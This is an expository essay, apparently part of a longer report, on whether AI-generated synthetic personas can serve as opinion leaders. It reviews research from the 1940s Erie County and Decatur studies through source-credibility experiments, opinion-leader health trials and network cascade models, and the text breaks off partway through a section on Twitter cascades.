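# Synthetic personas as opinion leaders: what diffusion research predicts and what the evidence shows

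## What are opinion leaders and synthetic personas?

An opinion leader is a person who influences the views of the people around them more than most people do, without having formal authority. Examples include the colleague everyone asks about which phone to buy and the neighbour who follows local politics and tells the street what the council is doing. The term comes from American research in the 1940s on how voters make up their minds. A synthetic persona is a fictional person who appears online with a face, voice or words generated by AI. Many have a name and a life story, and post regularly. Whether a synthetic persona can be an opinion leader depends largely on how the term is defined, because its use has shifted over eighty years from neighbours towards celebrities.

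### The two-step flow

The theory behind the term "opinion leader" is the two-step flow, in which media content reaches most people through opinion leaders, who follow the news more closely than others and pass it on in conversation. Its proponents contrasted it with an older "hypodermic" model, in which radio and newspapers inject ideas directly into isolated individuals. But few earlier researchers may have believed anything so crude, and *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025) treats that account of them as a caricature.

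The evidence on opinion leaders began with a study of voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. A team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld interviewed the same voters repeatedly, a method called a panel. The archived data set, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* (2006), covers four groups of about 600 people. Interviewers spoke to one group every month from May to November and reinterviewed each of the others once.

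Few voters changed their minds, and the media mostly strengthened views that people already held, according to *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023). Surprisingly, the few who did change credited "other people" as often as radio or newspapers, according to *His Master's Voice* (Katz, 2022), a lecture by Lazarsfeld's student and later co-author Elihu Katz. Helen Schneider, the graduate student who worked through the answers in 1943, made a stronger claim in a memo that Herrero found in the archive. She wrote that most of those who gave any reason said that someone had persuaded them. The interviewers also wrote profiles of 132 people who seemed to be opinion leaders, noting whether each came across as aggressive and convincing, but only 53 of them were selected.

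*The People's Choice* (1944), the book about the study, proposed the two-step flow in a speculative last chapter. Katz acknowledges that it was still a hypothesis then, because it rested on what people reported about their own influence.

Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955) reports the attempt to test it. Macfadden Publications paid for the fieldwork, which took place in Decatur, Illinois. Advertisers found the company's magazine for working-class women, *True Story*, unattractive, and research showing that its readers passed on what they read would have helped the company attract them. The sample was therefore all women. Kollár (2015) reports in *Decatur* that the study covered 718 women over 16, with interviews in June, August and December 1945 about household shopping, fashion, public affairs and cinema-going. A woman counted as an opinion leader in one of these areas if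 she said in two interviews that others had recently asked her advice on it, or if she said so only once but thought that people consulted her more than they did other women. The team then tried to find and interview the people whom respondents had named as giving or taking advice.

Leaders came from every social level. In household shopping, 27% of high-status women were leaders, against 21% of low-status women. Life stage made more difference. Among younger married women with two or more children, 38% were shopping leaders, and no other life-stage group exceeded 23%. The most sociable women, with many friends and club memberships, were about two and a half times as likely to be leaders as the least sociable. In two thirds of 66 cases, the shopping leader and the woman she advised had the same social status.

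The evidence on public affairs supported the theory less well. In *Media Sociology*, the sociologist Todd Gitlin (1978) pointed out that Katz and Lazarsfeld reported, but passed over, the finding that 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs between June and August involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. He also noted that 71% of the people named as having given shopping advice agreed that they had, compared with 37% for public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld suggested that the men who gave most of the political advice may have been poor informants, and memory is unreliable in any case. But the findings that support the theory also rely on memory, so Gitlin's objection stands, and the founding evidence is good for shopping and fashion but rather weak for politics.

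In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the studies since 1940 and called the hypothesis largely corroborated and considerably refined. Decades later he amended it, writing that two steps are probably too few, that people mostly alternate between giving and taking influence, and that influence tends to come from equals. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of research on social contagion, adds that Katz and Lazarsfeld offered the model as an approximation, and that it only later became a popular belief in a special class of influential people.

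### Three roles

Katz and Lazarsfeld defined an opinion leader as anyone likely to sway the people in his or her "immediate environment". In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, the network scientists Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds (2007) stress that this excludes columnists, critics, media personalities and heads of organisations, because their influence works through the media or through rank. They say Oprah Winfrey may well move public opinion, but they treat that as a separate question about media influence.

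Most later writers have not kept to the 1955 definition. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of how COVID-19 posts travelled on Italian Twitter, finds a two-step flow in which the "opinion leaders" between the news sources and the public are politicians, whom that definition excludes. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) likens online creators to church leaders and local activists because followers come to trust them personally. Katz himself was open to widening the term somewhat. His *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (2015) discusses the "parasocial leader", a media figure with whom people form a trusting, one-way attachment. His example is the radio singer Kate Smith, who urged millions of Americans to buy war bonds during the Second World War and whom many of them saw as a kind of mother.

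Since the word now covers so much, it helps to keep three roles apart.

The opinion leader in the Decatur study is someone followers know personally, from work, family or the neighbourhood, and can argue with. Gitlin points out that anyone can have this kind of influence and that it usually runs both ways, whereas only a few people have access to a mass audience.

An influencer addresses a large audience, most of whom do not know them personally. *The Influence Evolution*, a policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025), classifies influencers by audience size, from "nano influencers" with more than 1,000 followers to "mega influencers" with more than one million. Audiences often stay because of a parasocial relationship, the one-sided sense of knowing someone that Kate Smith's listeners had.

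An ordinary voice in a crowd has few followers and no special standing, and it matters because there are others like it. Watts and Dodds model a large class of decisions in which a person becomes more likely to choose something as more of the people around them choose it. In such cases, a hundred ordinary people who seem to agree may sway someone whom no single admired person could. Fake accounts can also fill this role most easily. When coordinated accounts create the false impression that many independent people agree, the result is called synthetic consensus.

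One person can hold all three roles in a day. A fitness influencer with 50,000 followers may also be the personally known leader on nutrition among her cousins and one voice among thousands on immigration.

### Synthetic personas

Two questions sort synthetic personas: how much does AI decide, and what does the audience know?

At one end of the first scale, people make every choice and use AI only to generate the pictures. Aitana López is the usual example. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera describe her as a fictional 25-year-old gamer and fitness enthusiast from Barcelona. Staff at the agency The Clueless design her and run her account, which has hundreds of thousands of followers and reportedly earns up to €10,000 a month. Further along, a language model writes the captions and answers messages while people choose the topics. At the far end is the AI-run persona, for which AI also decides what to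 post and when, with little human direction. In May 2025 Muñoz and Pericàs Riera wrote that no fully autonomous influencer yet existed, though they could easily imagine one in the near future.

The second question has two parts that people tend to treat as one. An account can disclose that its face is artificial and still hide who runs it and why. An openly virtual character could therefore serve an influence operation, which is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. But a persona that passes for human might only be selling gym clothes.

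Muñoz and Pericàs Riera use the same two dimensions, human control and transparency, to separate "AI avatars", "AI influencers" and "AI agents", but they apply the labels inconsistently. They define avatars as open about the person in control, yet they call Aitana an avatar while saying that agencies present such figures as if they were real. It seems safer to assess each account's human control and transparency than to rely on a label.

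Deepfakes and ordinary chat assistants are not synthetic personas. A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person and relies on that person's reputation, whereas a synthetic persona has to build its own. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT does not ordinarily pose as a person with a life, and its users know that they are typing to software. Meta's AI Studio, launched in July 2024, is a less clear case. It lets creators build a bot that replies to followers in the creator's own style, under a label saying that the reply comes from AI. The bot is not a synthetic persona either, because the creator is real and the audience is told about the software, although a follower who skims past the label may not notice that the reply comes from AI.

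### Ties, hubs, seeds and cascades

Researchers describe how ideas spread using terms from network research. A tie is a connection through which one person can influence another. People have fewer ties than acquaintances, since a person may know two hundred people but influence only four of them on a given topic. A hub is someone with far more ties than most. A seed is whoever has the message first, and a cascade is the chain of people who take it up after that.

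Suppose eight people live near each other. Ana runs the gardening club and has ties to Ben, Carla, Dev, Elsa and Femi. Dev also has a tie to Gita, and Gita has a tie to Hugo. There are no other ties. Ana is the hub because she has the most ties.

Ana hears that the bridge will close on Monday and tells her five contacts. One of them, Dev, tells Gita, who tells Hugo, so the cascade reaches all seven other people in three steps. If Hugo had been the seed, the news would have gone through Gita and Dev to Ana, and from her to her other four contacts, reaching all seven one step later. But if Dev never passes anything on, the news reaches five people when Ana is the seed and only two when Hugo is. How much it matters that the seed is a hub like Ana therefore depends on the behavior of Dev, whom nobody would consider influential.

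Watts and Dodds call a cascade local when it stops within a step or two of the seed, and global when only the size of the population limits it. People need to hear about a bridge closure only once. But if Ana wanted everyone to give up their cars, some neighbours would wait until a certain share of their contacts had done so. Researchers call that share the person's threshold.

In *The Influence "Paradox"*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) say that counting a person's ties is by far the most common way to identify opinion leaders by their network position. They warn that a well-placed person may still be cautious or slow to change. Position gives someone the capacity to spread an idea, but they may never use it.

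### Four measures of influence

Claims that someone is influential usually rest on one of four measures, and people often treat evidence for one measure as evidence for another.

Audience size is the number of people who follow an account or could see its posts. It is easy to count, and advertisers pay for it. Aitana's income shows that brands value access to her followers, but not whether any of them bought the products she advertised.

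Engagement is an audience's visible response to a post, such as likes, comments and shares. It does not always match audience size. *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) separates "influencers", accounts with very many incoming links, from "multipliers", accounts with very many outgoing ones. The influencers had the most followers, but the multipliers appeared in more trending topics, and only 19 accounts belonged to both groups. Much research uses shares because they are the easiest trace of a cascade to collect. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* calls them a first simple proxy for social contagion, though people also share posts to mock them.

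To measure a change of opinion, researchers need to know what people thought before and after a message, and preferably what similar people who never saw it thought. Without that comparison, they can mistake other changes for influence or miss influence entirely. Katz describes how friends can appear to have persuaded each other when people actually dropped the friends who disagreed with them and found new ones who didn't. Gitlin notes that the Decatur interviewers looked for influence only where a woman had changed her mind. They would have counted a woman as uninfluenced if she began to waver but her husband or a newspaper persuaded her to keep her original opinion.

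Behaviour change is a change in what people do, such as buying, voting or getting vaccinated. The Decatur study mixed behaviour with opinion. Its shopping question was whether a woman had bought a new product or brand, its public affairs question was whether she had changed her mind, and the book treated the answers as comparable. Gitlin thought this was the wrong way to study politics, and switching coffee does seem a smaller matter than switching sides on foreign policy. A later project by Katz, James Coleman and Herbert Menzel relied less on self-reports. They studied how a new antibiotic spread among doctors in four Midwestern towns by asking each doctor to name his closest colleagues, then searching pharmacy records for the date he first prescribed the drug.

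## What makes an opinion leader influential?

In his 1957 review, Katz used the antibiotic study, the Decatur study and other research to examine how people who influence others differ from the people they influence. He attributed the difference to who one is, what one knows and whom one knows.

"Who one is" matters when others value what a person embodies and want to be like them. Katz's example is fashion in Decatur, where younger women led. He thought this was because the culture prized youthfulness in women so highly. "What one knows" is competence on the topic. The doctors whom colleagues named most often were specialists in internal medicine, whom Katz regarded as the most scientific of the group. "Whom one knows" covers contacts inside the group, without whom a leader has nobody to advise, and contacts outside it, without whom a leader has little news to bring. The influential doctors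 went to more out-of-town meetings than their colleagues did.

Competence gives a person little influence unless other people talk to them. A retired pharmacist who moves to a village may know more about medicines than anyone else there, but she doesn't influence what her neighbours take until they start talking to her.

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers argues that people earn and keep opinion leadership through technical competence, social accessibility and conformity to the group's norms. Accessibility depends partly on manner. To find opinion leaders in the Scottish health service, Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues asked staff to name colleagues who answer questions fully and never seem too busy to help (*Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings...*, 2006).

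Opinion leaders also tend to conform to their group's norms. Rogers found that people often see the most innovative member of their group as a deviant and don't trust that person's judgement. Most opinion leaders are early adopters, who take up new things just after the innovators. According to *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, an online summary of the book, early adopters see how a new thing works out for the innovators before deciding, and the rest follow because they respect that caution. Rogers also found that leaders are more innovative than their followers only where the group's norms favour change. Leaders can lose their position too, for instance by coming to resemble the health workers or salespeople who recruited them. So leaders seem able to move a group only so far from its existing norms.

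### How researchers find leaders

Grimshaw and colleagues describe four ways of finding opinion leaders: asking people about themselves, asking everyone in a group whom they turn to, asking a few well-placed informants, and watching the group. *Identifying Opinion Leaders* (2008), a guide for health programmes, lists ten, including hiring celebrities and taking volunteers. These two are cheap, but neither includes a check that people listen to the person chosen.

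The Erie County and Decatur studies identified opinion leaders by self-report, but people may overrate their own influence. Grimshaw and colleagues also used self-report, asking staff six questions, such as how likely colleagues were to ask them for advice, and counting the top-scoring 20% as leaders. A rule like that labels some people as leaders in every group, even a group that has none. The answers also don't show whom each supposed leader influences.

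Peer nomination avoids some of this because the followers choose the leaders. *Network Interventions*, a 2012 review, counts at least 20 published studies that recruited leaders this way. In the Scottish survey, respondents could name up to three colleagues for each of three descriptions, roughly "explains things clearly", "knows the subject" and "cares about people". Anyone named by at least two people under all three descriptions counted as a leader.

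The results varied widely. In one region, the 40 family doctors who tried to answer the questions identified a single leader, named by 5% of them. Scotland's obstetricians and gynaecologists identified 20 leaders, named by 46% of those answering. Family doctors mostly named people in their own practice, so they had almost no leaders in common. The results also depend on who replies, and only 86 of the 211 family doctors in that region returned the form.

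The wording of the question mattered as much. When Grimshaw and colleagues asked the same family doctors specifically about heart disease, they found four leaders instead of one, covering 40% of respondents, and some were hospital cardiologists. Leaders on one condition were often not leaders on another, and most people who rated themselves as leaders were not named by their colleagues. A researcher who asks a vague question may therefore recruit someone whom colleagues like but would not consult on the topic being studied.

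Informants are quicker to consult than a whole group, but they know only the part of the group they see. A bartender, for example, can say who is popular in the bar but not necessarily elsewhere.

Network mapping goes further than counting nominations. Researchers ask everyone about their contacts, map all the connections and look for the people at the centre. This is expensive, and it shows who knows whom but not who persuades whom. As Katz warned, friendships between like-minded people can also be mistaken for influence. Hsiao and Christakis cite a 2015 study of media preferences by Thomas Friemel, who found that opinion leaders were no more influential than anyone else once he accounted for such friendships.

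Direct observation doesn't rely on people's memories, but it works best in small groups, and an observer can't hear private conversations or notice a neighbour who silently copies someone else.

### Trust and expertise

None of these methods explains why people accept advice from one person and reject the same advice from another. Psychologists have studied this by keeping the message the same and changing only its supposed source.

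*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, in which Yale history students read four short articles on current controversies. Five days earlier, they had given their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. One article asked whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students were told that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that the same text came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Beforehand, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. The other three articles were also attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source, and each student read two of each kind.

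Hovland and Weiss calculated the net shift in opinion as the percentage of cases in which students moved towards an article's position minus the percentage in which they moved away. It was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% with Oppenheimer as the source and zero with *Pravda*. But on the future of cinemas, a film gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, 16.7% against 12.9%. The numbers are small, but students may have thought the columnist knew about films.

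Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. So credibility affected whether they accepted the argument but had no visible effect on whether they learned the facts.

Four weeks later the gap had closed, with the net shift down to about 12% for trusted sources and up to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called this the "sleeper effect". They thought students had at first rejected what a distrusted source said, but with time stopped connecting the argument with its source, even if they could still remember who it was. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested the idea in 1953 by asking students for their opinions again after reminding some of them who had spoken. The gap came back among the students who were reminded.

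Researchers have often seen the gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted sources close since then, but they have had more trouble reproducing the rise for distrusted sources. The effect of credibility can fade quickly. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, an experiment on how people respond to retractions, used a 45-minute delay because the researchers expected the immediate effect of credibility to be gone by then. Fake news warning labels can also lose their effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes how the warning and the story become separated in memory, so that the story can become persuasive again.

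A student who read one article by Oppenheimer had no reason to think of him again, whereas an opinion leader, such as the colleague everyone asks about phones, is there every morning. Regular contact probably works like Kelman and Hovland's reminder, so an opinion leader's credibility should last longer than these experiments suggest. The subjects were also a captive audience, as Hovland and Weiss pointed out, while people ordinarily choose whom to listen to. The 1951 study had no neutral source, and Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to the rejection of distrusted sources, so it is unclear whether a trusted source is any more persuasive than an unknown one.

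Later work divides credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, as *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains. A drug company's sales representative may know more about a new pill than the doctor he is visiting, but the doctor will still discount what he says. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled the experiments and found that more credible sources were more persuasive by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations immediately after the message. This means roughly 65% of people who hear from the more credible source are more persuaded than the average person who hears from the less credible one.

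Most theories predict that people rely more on the source when they can't or won't think the argument through. Kumkale and colleagues found that pattern only among people who had no prior opinion on the topic. A leader's standing should therefore matter most on new questions, such as an unfamiliar product or a recent proposal, and less on questions where people have already formed opinions.

### Trials that recruited leaders

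If opinion leaders influence others, recruiting them to promote something should change what the people around them do. According to *A Summary of Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers knew of eight randomised trials by 2003 and counted them all as successes. Grimshaw and colleagues cite a less favourable review of eight evaluations in health care. Six of the seven trials that measured professional practice showed some improvement, but the improvement was both statistically and clinically important in only two.

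The largest body of evidence now comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 randomised trials, 20 of them in North America. In most of these, researchers asked health professionals to name influential colleagues, then had those colleagues teach recommendations based on the best evidence, in small groups or through visits.

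Eighteen trials measured how often professionals then followed the recommendations. The median gain over the comparison group was 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results fell between 3.5 and 14.6 points. If 50 out of 100 patients would otherwise have received the recommended treatment, about 61 would receive it with opinion leaders involved. Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, one step below high, because most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. Five trials compared opinion leaders alone with no intervention. Their median gain was 9.15 points, with a range of -0.3 to 15, so at least one trial found no gain.

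It is much less clear whether patients benefited, since only three trials addressed that question and Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence very low. They also could not say what made some leaders more effective than others, because few trials described what the leaders did. Still, a gain of around ten points is respectable for an intervention that consists largely of talking. But the conditions were favourable, as the leaders were real colleagues, the advice was backed by research, and following it was already part of the listeners' job.

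HIV prevention was a harder test because it required people to change their private lives. In *HIV risk behavior reduction following intervention with key opinion leaders of population* (1991), Kelly, St. Lawrence and colleagues trained popular gay men in a small American city to recommend safer sex to their friends. According to *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, the city was Biloxi, Mississippi, and bartenders at gay clubs pointed out the popular patrons. The men attended four weekly 90-minute sessions with a good deal of role play, and each agreed to have at least 14 conversations. They wore badges with the project's logo to prompt questions.

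Before the programme, 36.9% of men surveyed at the clubs reported unprotected anal sex in the previous two months. Afterwards, 27.5% did, while two comparison cities showed little or no change. The drop is large for a programme built on casual conversation, but the study compared one city with two others, and the CDC keeps it out of its "best evidence" category for that reason. The figures are also self-reported, and the researchers surveyed a fresh sample each time instead of following the same men.

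Kelly's team later saw the same pattern when it extended the programme to the two comparison cities. A larger replication in 1997 had serious gaps, because the analysis left out eight of the 16 intended communities. British trials among gym users in London and in gay bars in Glasgow found little or no change, as aidsmap's *'Opinion leader' campaign in young black gay men achieves significant reductions in unsafe sex* notes. Kelly replied that the British programmes had left out essential parts of his method, so they had not really tested it. *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention* lists nine such parts, including training 15% of the target population as leaders. Elford, Bolding and Sherr (2004) responded to Kelly in *Popular opinion leaders in London* on behalf of their London trial, which had found no significant effect across the community.

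The biggest test came from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010) covers 20 to 40 venues each in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe, from Russian trade school dormitories to Indian wine shops. The researchers paired similar venues and randomly chose one in each pair to get trained opinion leaders. They followed 18,147 people for two years, according to aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*.

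Reported unprotected sex fell by about 33% both in the venues with leaders and in those without them. New sexually transmitted infections fell by roughly 20% in both groups. Genital herpes was rarer in the venues with leaders in China and Russia, but with so many comparisons, a couple of differences like that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation is that the comparison group got too much help. Everyone in the trial received testing and treatment for infections, repeated counselling, access to condoms and a 45-minute interview about their sexual behaviour at each visit. Kelly's comparison cities had little beyond leaflets and posters. If intensive services had already persuaded most people who could be persuaded, the leaders had nothing left to add. This is plausible, but the trial could not confirm it because no group received the leaders without the services. An equally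 simple explanation is that Kelly's early result was partly luck, or came from men giving interviewers answers they had learned from the badges.

Together, the trials suggest that recruited leaders can shift behaviour by about ten points when the advice is welcome and little else is reaching people. They don't support the idea that popular people can persuade a community to do whatever they recommend.

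### Influential and susceptible people

A recruited leader may succeed by being persuasive or because the people nearby were ready to change, and most trials can't separate the two explanations. Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker did so in a Facebook experiment, *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012).

Aral and Walker used an app on which people shared opinions about films. When someone used it, the app could automatically notify the person's friends of this, and the researchers had it pick at random which friends to notify. The user chose neither the recipients nor the wording, so the results were not confounded by friends adopting the same things because they are alike. Aral and Walker compared friends who had received a notice with friends who had not, to estimate how much each kind of sender raised adoption and how readily each kind of recipient responded.

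In a sample of 1.3 million users, men were more influential than women, but women had more influence over men than over other women, so influence depended on the recipient as well as the sender. Younger people were more susceptible than older ones, and married people were the least susceptible. Influential people were less susceptible than others and tended to have influential friends, whereas susceptible people did not cluster together.

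Influential people's lower susceptibility to influence makes them harder to recruit, since anyone who wants to use their influence must first influence them. It also undermines the idea that influence is a fixed trait, which the label "influencer" implies. Aral and Walker studied a free app and automatic notifications, which involve no conversation and hardly any risk, so their results on age and sex may not carry over to politics or health, though the distinction between influence and susceptibility should hold more widely.

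### Authority without acquaintance

So far, this section has covered people who can reach each other. The usual explanation for an influencer's sway over strangers is the parasocial relationship. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, after noticing that television hosts talked to the camera as if chatting to a friend and that viewers responded in kind.

People normally judge whether someone is trustworthy by dealing with them over time. A follower who has spent three years watching an influencer cook, complain about the landlord and mourn a dog feels they have much the same evidence. They know the influencer's tastes and temper, and so feel able to judge the advice. In Katz's terms, the influencer is strong on "who one is" and also seems accessible, though the accessibility is mostly an impression.

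According to a review from the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, lifestyle and wellness influencers became sources of medical advice for many people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their authority came from seeming authentic and close to their followers, not from any training. Some of that authenticity is deliberately produced, and the review cites Crystal Abidin's term "calibrated amateurism" for content that influencers carefully make look unpolished.

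Most of the evidence that opinion leaders change behaviour comes from marketing. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Barari, Eisend and Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments and found that influencers significantly affect both engagement and purchases compared with other kinds of brand endorsement. Researchers disagree about why. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) covered 53 studies and found that credibility, trustworthiness and perceived expertise best explained people's attitudes, and that parasocial relationships were also essential. MediaCat's *Influencer marketing* reports on another meta-analysis, in which purchases depended most on how direct and personal an influencer's posts felt, ahead of follower numbers and perceived expertise. Both findings can be true if expertise shapes what followers think of a product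 and closeness does more to make them buy it.

Political opinion is a harder case, and the best evidence on it comes from the field experiment in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. Researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them for passing quizzes on the content. The paid participants who followed creators with at least some political content moved towards liberal policy positions. Mostly apolitical creators had more effect per political video, and participants found them more trustworthy. That fits the parasocial account well, since followers who came for something else had less reason to be on guard. But payment kept people watching who might otherwise have scrolled past, so the experiment shows what sustained attention can do, not how often creators get it.

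Parasocial authority also has limits that acquaintance does not. It depends on an impression of real life that followers can stop believing, and audiences quickly turn on people they decide are inauthentic, according to the Social Science Research Council's review. Meta faced the same reaction in early 2025 over AI-generated profiles with invented life stories. An influencer also cannot, as a friend could, notice that a particular follower is wavering and answer her doubt.

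Neighbours and influencers also face different sanctions. A neighbour who gives bad advice still has to live near the people who took it. An influencer's followers can leave, but they rarely know each other well enough to hold the influencer to account together. When YouTube banned the influencer Andrew Tate in 2022, he presented the ban as proof that he was telling the truth, and according to the review, his audience arguably grew.

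### What a leader must have

The list below covers opinion leaders in the original sense, people their followers know personally. The notes on what each item requires are inferences from the research above, not findings.

- Competence on the topic. This requires a history, because people judge advice by how earlier advice turned out. It requires a body only where the knowledge comes from physical experience, such as feeding a family or taking a drug.
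- Qualities that the group admires or shares. This requires a body and a history when the appeal is that the leader has lived the same kind of life.
- Trustworthiness. This requires a history, and accountability to neighbours strengthens it, because a person who must face the consequences has a reason to be honest.
- Accessibility. This requires time and a willingness to answer, but not a body, since a leader can give advice by phone or message.
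- Conformity to the group's norms. This requires a history in the group and accountability to its members, who notice when someone strays.
- Contacts inside the group and beyond it. These require a history, since people take time to get to know each other.
- Willingness to take up the idea and talk about it. This requires none of the three.

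## Do ideas need well-connected people to spread widely?

Of the things an opinion leader needs, only contacts might explain how one person's view reaches a whole town. Rogers argued that adoption takes off once opinion leaders adopt something new and tell others about it. He thought this was why the number of adopters over time usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Watts and Dodds call the wider idea the "influentials hypothesis" and point out that the curve is not evidence for it, because standard diffusion models produce the same S-shape even when everyone in the population is identical.

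As in the bridge closure example, how far a popular person's idea travels also depends on whether her contacts pass it on. On the whole, simulations, Twitter data and field trials suggest that well-connected people help ideas spread somewhat, but that ideas rarely need them to spread widely.

### The threshold model

Watts and Dodds simulated populations of 10,000 people who each choose whether to switch from an old option to a new one. People switch once the share of their contacts who have switched reaches their threshold. For someone with a threshold of 0.2, seeing 19% of their contacts switch has no effect.

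The number of contacts who must adopt an idea before a person does is their threshold multiplied by their number of contacts, rounded up. Suppose Ana, who runs the gardening club, has five contacts and a threshold of 0.2. Since 0.2 × 5 = 1, she adopts as soon as one of them does. If the club grows and she has ten contacts, she needs two, and with fifty she would need ten. Having more contacts lets Ana pass an idea on to more people, but also makes her harder to win over.

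There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) cites a laboratory experiment in which people in groups of 24 tried to anticipate the majority's choice, and their decisions fitted a threshold of one half. It also cites a reanalysis of how hybrid corn spread among American farmers, in which a threshold model explained the spread better than a model of disease-like spread.

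The simulation also needs an influence network, a map of who can sway whom. In the basic version, each person influences a few others picked at random. In principle, how many people someone influences already reflects their expertise and standing on the topic. Influence can run in both directions and continue for many steps, whereas in the two-step flow it stops after two. Watts and Dodds define influentials as the 10% of people who influence the most others. They admit the cut-off is arbitrary but found that it had little effect on their conclusions.

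Each run begins with one person switching, and the researchers count how many others follow. They repeat this many times with new networks and compare the cascades started by influentials with those started by average people.

Whether an idea spreads widely depends mostly on the people who adopt it after a single contact has done so, a group Watts and Dodds call the critical mass. At a threshold of 0.2, this group includes anyone with five contacts or fewer. If enough of them have ties to one another, they form a web that runs through the whole population. An idea that enters this web spreads along it, and everyone else then sees enough adopters to follow. Without such a web, the cascade stops within a step or two.

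More ties therefore give an idea more routes to spread, but they also make each person harder to influence, because each waits for more contacts to adopt it first. Large cascades happen only when people have neither very few ties nor very many, a range Watts and Dodds call the "cascade window", within which almost anyone can start one.

Influentials, the most influential 10% of people, started larger cascades than average people, but usually not by much. In networks where the average person influenced three others, an influential directly swayed about six, yet the resulting cascades were barely larger than average. Influentials also weren't the ones who kept cascades going. Early adopters were somewhat more influential than average in sparse networks and less so in dense ones, but in neither case did they match the top 10%. Watts and Dodds conclude that big shifts in opinion come mainly from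 "easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people". They compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry wood rather than on any special quality of the spark.

### When influentials did matter

In the basic model, influentials had an effect out of proportion to their direct influence only in a narrow range of networks that were almost too dense for large cascades. Watts and Dodds then changed their assumptions one at a time to see whether influentials would matter more.

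One objection to the basic model is that nobody in it is very influential. When the average person sways three others, the most influential of the 10,000 sways only about 12. The researchers built networks with the same average in which the top person sways 119. At the sparse edge of the window, influentials in these networks started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly swayed only about six times as many people as the average person did. But cascades were generally smaller in these unequal networks. Even the influentials there did worse than average people in the more equal networks, because the easily influenced people had fewer contacts to pass the idea on to.

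Real people also belong to groups, such as families and workplaces. Adding groups to the model let cascades happen over a wider range of densities but made influentials less important. In the most tightly knit version, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people did, because they mostly dealt with other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

The threshold rule makes popular people hard to influence, which may bias the model against influentials. Watts and Dodds tried replacing it with a rule from epidemiology, under which every encounter with an adopter carries the same independent chance of "infection". Popular people are then easier to influence because they have more encounters. But influentials' advantage in starting cascades shrank further, since average people could now start large ones too. The exception was sparse networks with very unequal influence, where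 the most influential people were among the first to adopt and so helped spread the idea.

Other objections are harder to answer with more simulations. Nobody had good data on who influences whom, and in 2009 Watts and Dodds described their own model networks as "simple and unrealistic". They also noted that records of who emails whom are a poor substitute for that data because they don't show who pays attention to whom.

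The model also counts every contact equally. A person might ignore five neighbours but switch medicines because one trusted pharmacist did. The model allows for the pharmacist's standing only by letting her influence more people, but her real advantage may be that she influences each of them more strongly. This seems the most serious gap for studying opinion leaders, since the experiments on source credibility suggest that who is speaking matters a good deal.

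Thresholds may also vary in ways that favour well-connected people. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) analyses networks in which people differ both in their thresholds and in their number of ties. The best-connected people dominate the spread when enough people have thresholds close to zero; otherwise, it depends on people with few ties. The case against influentials is therefore weaker for ideas that many people, including the well-connected, would adopt with very little prompting.

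Finally, the model covers only people who influence others in person, so Watts and Dodds's 2007 results can't settle how much a modern influencer matters. At the time, they thought a popular blogger was more like a newspaper columnist than a trusted friend. By 2009 they described bloggers' influence as probably unlike either word of mouth or mass media, because bloggers address a potentially global audience and still talk with their readers.

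### Predicting cascades on Twitter

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked actual cascades on Twitter, using links that users posted over two months in late 2009. It covers 74 million cascades started by 1.6 million users. The researchers counted it as influence when someone posted a link after an account they followed had posted it. Watts was one of the researchers, so the study isn't a fully independent check on his earlier work.

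They included every cascade they could trace, whether or not it spread. People usually look for influencers after something has succeeded, and then credit whoever started it. A collection of famous cascades would leave out similar people whose posts didn't spread.

Most posts were never reposted. The average cascade had 1.14 people in it, including the person who started it, or roughly one repost for every seven posts. A few links spread to thousands of people, and the longest chains had nine steps.

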